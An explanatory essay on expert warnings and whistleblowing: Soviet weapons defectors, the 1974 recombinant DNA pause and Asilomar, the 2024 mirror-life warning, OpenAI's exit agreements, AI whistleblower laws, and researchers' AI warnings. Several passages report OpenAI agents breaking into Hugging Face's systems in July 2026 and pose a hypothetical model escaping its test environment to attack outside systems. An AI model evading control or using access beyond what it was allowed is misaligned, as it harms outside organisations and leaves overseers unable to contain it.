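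The explanation fits other cases less well. Yeltsin had his own reasons to expose Soviet crimes, and he might have admitted to the germ-weapons programme under less foreign pressure. The January 1991 visits are stronger evidence of Western leverage, because they took place while Gorbachev was still in power and his officials were still lying. Outside pressure also had little to do with Russia's agreement to the new chemical schedules in 2019. Russia had won entries of its own and gave up little by agreeing. In April 2018 it had announced that it would demolish the site where Soviet chemists first developed Novichok, and if it finished before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new rules.

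A government that is willing to act on disclosures may also act on a false one, as the United States did with Curveball's story about Iraqi germ laboratories. Bush and Thatcher were willing to act on Pasechnik's account too, but they sent experts to inspect the institutes he had described.

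## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: biologists who warned about their own research

Vanunu, Pasechnik and Mirzayanov exposed existing weapons programmes. In 1974, and again in 2024, biologists warned about organisms that nobody had yet made, and some of the research they wanted to stop was their own. The 1974 group asked for a pause while they worked out safety rules, whereas the 2024 group wanted an indefinite halt unless someone could show that the danger was not real.

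### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that combines pieces from different sources. Bacteria use restriction enzymes to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. Each enzyme cuts wherever a specific short sequence occurs. Many leave a few unpaired letters at each end, so two pieces with matching ends stick together even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium. Another enzyme seals the join. Biologists can then insert the new DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and one altered cell can produce billions of copies overnight.

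In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan that summer during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg. Pollack feared that a laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria, which could settle in the gut, spread to other people and expose them to tumour genes. Any cancers might take decades to appear, by which time nobody would connect them with the experiment.

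Berg first thought the objection was exaggerated, but he could not show that the risk was zero. He cancelled the plan to put the joined DNA into bacteria, though his team still joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube and published the method in 1972.

### The letter of July 1974

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simpler method that almost any molecular biology laboratory could use. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*.

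The 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter urged caution about splicing animals' own DNA into bacteria, since it might contain hidden tumour viruses. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The letter acknowledged that its concerns were based on a judgement of potential risk, with little experimental evidence.

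The request had no legal force, but there is no well-documented case of anyone breaking the pause. NIH created the committee that October.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists from the United States, and the rest came from about a dozen other countries, including the Soviet Union. A few lawyers took part, and 16 journalists watched. Few participants specialised in infectious disease, and nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

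The participants agreed that the precautions for each experiment should match its estimated risk. They combined physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, with biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, strongly promoted biological containment. The participants also agreed to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as splicing DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

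Watson, who had signed the letter, now argued against formal rules. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which strengthened the case for agreed precautions. The next morning the organisers put their statement to a vote, and only a few people objected.

### From the guidelines of 1976 to the exemptions of 1982

NIH's advisory committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one like those used for the deadliest viruses. They also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Experiments with DNA from most mammals required P3 and EK2. Experiments with DNA from primates, which was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people, required either a P4 laboratory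 or EK3 bacteria.

In an EK2 system, no more than one cell in 100 million could be able to keep the spliced DNA going outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might still do so after a spill:

10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁴

Biological containment therefore could not replace physical containment, and the guidelines generally limited cultures of spliced bacteria to ten litres. The first approved EK2 strain took more than a year to develop. It depended on nutrients not found in the human gut, and bile killed it.

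The rules affected the race to produce human insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to clone the human gene in a P4 laboratory. Genentech, a new company that Boyer had co-founded, succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, which needed less containment.

Evidence against the feared accident accumulated quickly. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that splicing was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Scientists at NIH then ran a version of Berg's cancelled experiment, giving mice *E. coli* that carried DNA from a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1979, and by 1982 most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

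Berg's group feared an epidemic. That fear now looks mistaken, because the precautions largely ended and biologists went on splicing genes for four decades without one. The warning was still reasonable in 1974, when nobody had done the tests. It delayed some research by months and made other work expensive for several years. Berg suffered no retaliation and shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

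The warning almost certainly affected policy, because NIH created the committee requested in the letter and based its guidelines on the Asilomar statement. Later versions of those guidelines still bind institutions that receive NIH money for this research.

### Who decided what counted as a risk

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The scientists at Asilomar had also defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which molecular biologists could claim to solve. They left it to others to decide whether companies should own altered organisms or parents should choose their children's genes. Other critics thought the rules were too weak. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that nobody could recall a new form of life after releasing it.

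Berg and other defenders of Asilomar reply that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in the few days available. Congress's record supports their argument, since members introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none, partly because biologists lobbied against them.

What happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that laypeople could have taken part without causing deadlock. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of residents to study them. Within about six months the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council then agreed.

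Asilomar's omission of biological weapons was more serious. Biopreparat, which Pasechnik later exposed, was meant partly to apply the new genetics to germ warfare, and its programme continued in secret while Soviet scientists discussed laboratory safety in California. Discussing weapons there would probably not have exposed the programme, but the meeting's success gave the misleading impression that scientists had dealt with the main dangers of gene splicing.

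### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many biological molecules are chiral, which means they come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules, which are useful as medicines because the body's enzymes fit the normal forms and do not easily break down the mirrored ones. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules. Evolution cannot produce one because all of the molecules would have to reverse at once.

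In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious research for the US National Science Foundation. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and Michael Kay, two biochemists who had hoped to help create such cells, later changed their minds and signed the warning against them.

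Also in 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ornes writes that someone in its biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life.

### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a warning published in *Science*, had 38 authors working in nine countries, including China and the United States. Most of them had begun as sceptics. The accompanying technical report had 24 authors and ran to 299 pages (Myers, *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*).

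They first argue that a mirror bacterium could find nutrients it can use. Most natural sugars and amino acids would be poor food for it, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow well on such nutrients alone, so its mirror version should too, and genetic engineers might later enable it to digest normal glucose.

A healthy person's immune system regularly clears bacteria that enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. To do this, immune cells have to recognise the shapes of bacterial molecules. To trigger many antibodies, they also have to cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the fragments. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the body even without any special ability to cause disease. Plants and other animals appear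 to have similar weaknesses, so it might infect a very wide range of species.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that such a bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror antibiotics, but no one could treat whole ecosystems with them.

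They also rejected the solution that had made agreement possible at Asilomar. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, much like the weakened *E. coli* of 1976. But evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and someone else could remove it fairly easily once the organism existed. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They called on funders to refuse to support such work and on governments to consider monitoring purchases of the chemicals needed to make mirror DNA. They recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research and medicine.

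### What institutions had done by late 2026

Institutions first responded by holding meetings, including workshops at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 that nearly a hundred experts attended. Other experts met in Manchester and at the US National Academies. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that by February 2026, American funders had declined to support the creation of mirror life and Britain's main public research funder had issued guidance.

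International bodies also issued warnings, though none of them has the power to stop a laboratory. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) said mirror life offered few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times.

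The strongest measure was the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to this category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban purely computational design unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

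The warning probably explains the footnote, since few officials had heard of mirror bacteria before 2024. The policy as a whole had other causes. President Trump had ordered it in May 2025, after years of argument over research on dangerous viruses and the origin of Covid-19.

### Doubts about the danger and the red line

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive well in a world of normal molecules. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British government science advisers said that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. These objections weaken the worst predictions, but a microbe that infected only a few crops or animals could still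 do permanent damage.

This dispute will be hard to settle by experiment. Biologists could test the 1974 fear about recombinant DNA by feeding altered bacteria to mice, and the results justified relaxing the rules. But the decisive test of a mirror bacterium would require making one. Scientists can safely study how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but this would not show how a whole organism would behave in a body or a lake.

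Estimates of how soon mirror life could be built also vary. Adamala and her co-authors wrote that it was probably at least a decade away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates 10 to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell of normal handedness from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The same techniques could one day help someone build a mirror cell.

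Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks that mirror bacteria are far beyond present science, but his own research makes it hard to decide where work toward them should stop. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life* reports that he is trying to build a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce long-lasting medicines or enzymes that break down plastic, but it could also make the proteins for a mirror cell. WHO says some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. Adamala and her co-authors put the line later, at a full mirror genome or enough proteins to build a cell.

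Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar applies here too, because people who make mirror molecules helped decide that the molecules should stay unrestricted. The decision has a good independent justification, since a molecule that cannot reproduce cannot spread like a bacterium. But Zhu (2025) points out in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* that some mirror molecules might be toxic or become long-lasting pollutants.

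### Why biologists could agree to pause

Only a few laboratories were doing either kind of work when the warnings appeared. Their leaders knew one another, so persuading a few dozen people was nearly enough, and anyone who cheated would have found it hard to publish. Most of the funding was public, so NIH could enforce its guidelines in 1976 by threatening to withdraw grants, without a new law. The American policy of 2026 works the same way.

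The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA and mirror life had no finished product to give up, whereas companies were already selling AI systems when people called for a pause in AI development. Biologists expected great benefits from gene splicing, however, so they accepted only a short delay. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid before NIH had approved it, and later destroyed the clones. Mirror bacteria offer much less, because chemists can make the useful molecules without them, so a permanent ban would give up few benefits.

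Finally, neither group thought a military rival was ahead. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when many of the warnings about them were made. An army could not confine a mirror bacterium to enemy territory. With gene splicing, though, Western scientists did not know about the Soviet programme. Had they known about Biopreparat in 1974, some would probably have argued that a pause would let the Soviet Union get ahead.

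The conditions that favour a pause on mirror life could change. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company building mirror life and promising to contain it. Such a company would not need a federal grant, and as of late 2026 no binding international rule prohibited it from trying.

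## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on AI whistleblowers

The biologists who warned about mirror life did so in *Science*, under their own names. Most people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, work for companies, which can require them to stay silent to keep their pay. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did this until May 2024. After one researcher refused its terms, legislators in California and Washington began writing laws for AI insiders.

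### What Kokotajlo refused to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of future profits. The units vested over time and were then supposed to belong to the employee. But people who left had 60 days to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and they could not reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its occasional sales of staff units to investors, which were the main way to turn units into cash.

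Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million, while Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts it at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

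The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in the papers and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried Altman's signature. The signature made his explanation less convincing, though it does not prove that he had read the clauses.

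Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from earlier non-disparagement promises, except where it had made the same promise in return. Former employees were still bound by their confidentiality duties.

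The disclosure clearly changed company policy, since OpenAI reversed itself within days and had shown no earlier sign that it would. A threat of this size can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, so Altman's point that OpenAI had never enforced the clause matters less than it seems. The reversal did not show whether Kokotajlo's fears about AI were correct.

### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

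On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
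- Current and former staff could raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already granted most of the first request. The last request was much larger, because the employee would in practice decide when the other channels had failed.

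In July 2024, unnamed OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding people who want to report possible breaches of securities law to it. The insiders said OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports, and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the government and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to make lawful disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, publicised the complaint. The SEC usually keeps such matters confidential, and no outcome is publicly known.

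### Dangers that break no law

The SEC complaint concerned securities law, although the insiders' main worry was the danger of AI. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and existing laws usually protect private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in 2024 that the company had broken copyright law, but someone who fears that a lawful model could help cause a disaster has no comparable violation to report.

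Federal government employees have broader protection. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, they may disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and her co-authors, who campaign for stronger protection, note that most states protect private employees only when they report legal violations, and that New York is the exception. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff of publicly traded companies, but their disclosures must involve fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

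Congress has often filled gaps in whistleblower protection one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces this approach to a 1978 law for the nuclear energy industry. Sarbanes-Oxley followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. An AI law would be unusual in coming before a catastrophe.

AI employees also have particular reasons to stay quiet. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity, so an engineer on that pay would have roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity at stake. Foreign employees who lose their job may also lose their right to stay in the country. An employer might also argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing her job and so was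 not a whistleblower.

### California, Congress and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill that also protected whistleblowers. Grassley, Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators introduced the federal bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act.

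| | SB 53 | S. 1792 and the amendment | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work |
| What they may report | A danger from "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology | A breach of the AI Act or of EU law in other listed areas |
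| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, Congress, managers and colleagues with power to act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees; lawyers disagree about damages | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation | Set by national law; the employer has to prove that a dismissal had another cause |

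SB 53 is the narrowest of these. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon, committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Gantt notes that a chatbot that contributes to users' psychotic episodes would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk, but would count as a danger to public health under the federal bill.

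SB 53 also requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for company directors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer, but whistleblower lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government object that SB 53 does not expressly allow compensation.

The federal bill would give employees a clearer route to compensation. They could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court, where they would have to show only that their disclosure was a "contributing factor" in their punishment. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the bill's most important feature to be its protection for employees who report dangers that break no law. The text published by the U.S. Congress defines the violation as "any failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026),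 in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to delete those words. They fear that employees would have to prove both the danger and the company's poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure.

They may overstate the burden, since employees would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond. But nobody knows how courts would interpret "appropriately", and an employee deciding whether to speak cannot wait years for rulings to settle the question.

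### The defence bill of December 2026

Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. The defence bill offered a better chance, because Congress passes one every year. But senators file far more amendments than they adopt, and negotiators from both chambers then decide what stays in the final text.

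The amendment's fate was still unclear in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the final bill within days. She wrote that congressional leaders had approved the inclusion of three measures on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and she did not mention whistleblowers. Her article was about chips, so the omission is only weak evidence that negotiators had left the protections out.

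If Congress does not pass S. 1792 before its current term ends in January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes new Democratic majorities in both chambers that are eager to investigate technology companies. This may help, since Coons is a Democrat and the bill already has support from both parties.

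Whistleblower protections can also fail because of opposition to the larger bills that contain them. Utah's HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue and required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House opposed the whole bill.

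The exit agreements probably influenced the laws that followed. Grassley publicised the SEC complaint ten months before he introduced S. 1792, and both that bill and California's SB 53 limit contracts that prevent protected reports. SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and its transparency rules came later. But the central phrase of S. 1792 comes from a much older law, and Senator Coons's office (2025) gave a broader reason for the bill: companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators do. The controversy at OpenAI may explain why legislators took up AI whistleblowing in 2025, but only California had clearly passed a binding law by early December 2026.

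### An employee who fears an escape

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests whether a new model can break out of the closed computer system where her company evaluates it. She concludes that it probably can, and that it might then attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked those of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. She thinks hospitals could be affected and expects about a dozen serious injuries and $200 million in damage, but her company has so far broken no law.

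Under SB 53, her job qualifies and "evading control" is one of the listed ways a model can cause harm, but her estimate falls below both thresholds. She could argue that a much worse outcome is foreseeable, since the law refers to a risk and not to the most likely result, but that argument is untested. She would have a stronger case if the company had skipped a containment test that its published safety plan promised. She could report that as a breach of SB 53, however small the expected damage. A colleague in sales who noticed the same breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

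The federal bill would protect her better. A dozen serious injuries could be a "substantial and specific" danger, and Sayidali and her co-authors note that courts have not required a catastrophe before federal employees may speak. But a strict reading of the bill could leave her first warning to her manager unprotected, because the company would not yet have failed to respond. If the model might copy itself to outsiders' computers, she could instead call the weakness a security lapse that could let them acquire it. If her manager ignored her and she then went to Congress, her claim to protection would be much stronger. The defence-bill amendment would give much the same result.

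Someone who works for an outside group that tests an AI model might have no whistleblower protection. Gitau and his co-authors explain that such groups often work with AI developers through partnerships, so their staff are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar gap in coverage. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under that law failed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the public company.

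The EU partly avoids the problem of dangers that break no law, because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignored the engineer's finding might therefore be breaking the law, and an employee in Paris or Dublin could report it to the AI Office. The engineer in San Francisco could report it there too, but European law would give her little help if her employer dismissed her. It is also less clear how the Act applies to a model the company has never offered in Europe.

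In practice, she would have little protection against dismissal in 2026 unless she could identify a breach of the law or make the case that there was a risk of a much larger disaster.

### Company policies and disputed dismissals

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline, in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, was still campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

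A published policy lets outsiders compare promises, but it does not show whether anyone uses the reporting channel or what happens to those who do. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports, but only from January 2027. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, months before the legal protection began. Supporters of whistleblower laws often cite evidence from other industries. Ganz and Koch quote research that whistleblowers there uncover 40 per cent of fraud, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. But fraud usually leaves records that an investigator can check, so these figures may not apply to predictions about what a model will do.

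The known dismissals are hard to judge because the two sides give different reasons. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had sent board members a memo about weak protection against foreign theft of the company's technology, and that the company later cited the memo as a reason for firing him. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and said his concerns did not lead to his departure. S. 1792 would probably have covered the memo, since it described a security lapse, but Aschenbrenner would still have had to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal.

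In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and her co-authors, citing The Wall Street Journal, write that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone. The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover the risk to children from sexual content.

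Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer at the robotics company Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him days after he warned that its humanoid robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

Gitau and his co-authors want Congress to create a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This presumption would have made little difference to the executive unless the law also broadened what people may report. For those whose reports qualify, it would put more of the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the evidence about its reasons.

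### Trade secrets and false alarms

AI companies have good reason to worry about what whistleblowers might release. The design of a leading model can be worth billions of dollars, and a careless disclosure of how to defeat its safeguards could help the criminals the whistleblower wanted to stop. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. Again, this does not cover an AI employee who reports a danger that is lawful.

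Mistaken reports are a harder problem. Most employees see only part of a company's work, and someone who fears an escape may not know about a safeguard another team has built. All three sets of rules protect people who were wrong but had reasonable grounds. Requiring proof of a disaster in advance would protect almost nobody. But an honest mistake might force a company to delay a release or defend a lawsuit. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also file a report first, and a 90-day presumption would make that more tempting.

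These concerns are a reason to keep the words that Gitau and his co-authors want to remove from the federal bill. If the law protects only reports about a company's failure to respond, an employee has a reason to let the company fix the problem, or correct the employee's own mistake, before going to the government. A clearer law would protect internal warnings about any substantial danger, but protect outside reports only after the company has responded inadequately, except in emergencies. Officials also need to be able to check the reports they receive. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have access to technical experts, which would help with false alarms as well as real dangers.

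The main remaining disagreement is whether the law should protect public warnings. The EU protects them when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch advised against copying this protection in the United States because it would be unprecedented there, although federal employees can sometimes take unclassified concerns to the press. Yet in the same month, they and their colleagues recommended adding it to S. 1792. SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, though Bloomberg Government describes it as allowing employees to speak publicly. S. 1792 has a similar limit. Kokotajlo had wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and neither measure would directly stop a company from asking departing staff to give up that freedom.

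## AI researchers' public warnings, 2023–2026, and the response

A year before Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement, prominent AI researchers began telling the public that the technology might escape human control. At that point no AI system had done serious harm by acting on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into another company's computers. Many more insiders then spoke out and reached a far larger audience. Because they spoke after the break-in, it is hard to tell how much governments and companies were responding to them and how much to the break-in itself.

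### Two public statements and a resignation in 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if developers would not agree to it. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major developer paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

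Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, revealed on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company, and added that Google had acted responsibly. His was an expert warning rather than whistleblowing, since he alleged no wrongdoing and disclosed no secrets. Hinton had not signed the pause letter because he expected China to carry on anyway. He called for much more research on how to control AI. At 75, with his reputation secure, he risked less than most people who resign. He shared a Nobel Prize the following year.

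On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement called for no particular measure, which helps explain why the heads of AI companies could sign it without changing what their companies did.

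Governments responded in 2023. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The warnings probably helped put extinction on the agenda, but ChatGPT's popularity had already made AI a political subject, and White House officials had met the companies' chief executives before the one-sentence statement appeared. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has lasted, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before these warnings.

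### The break-in at Hugging Face

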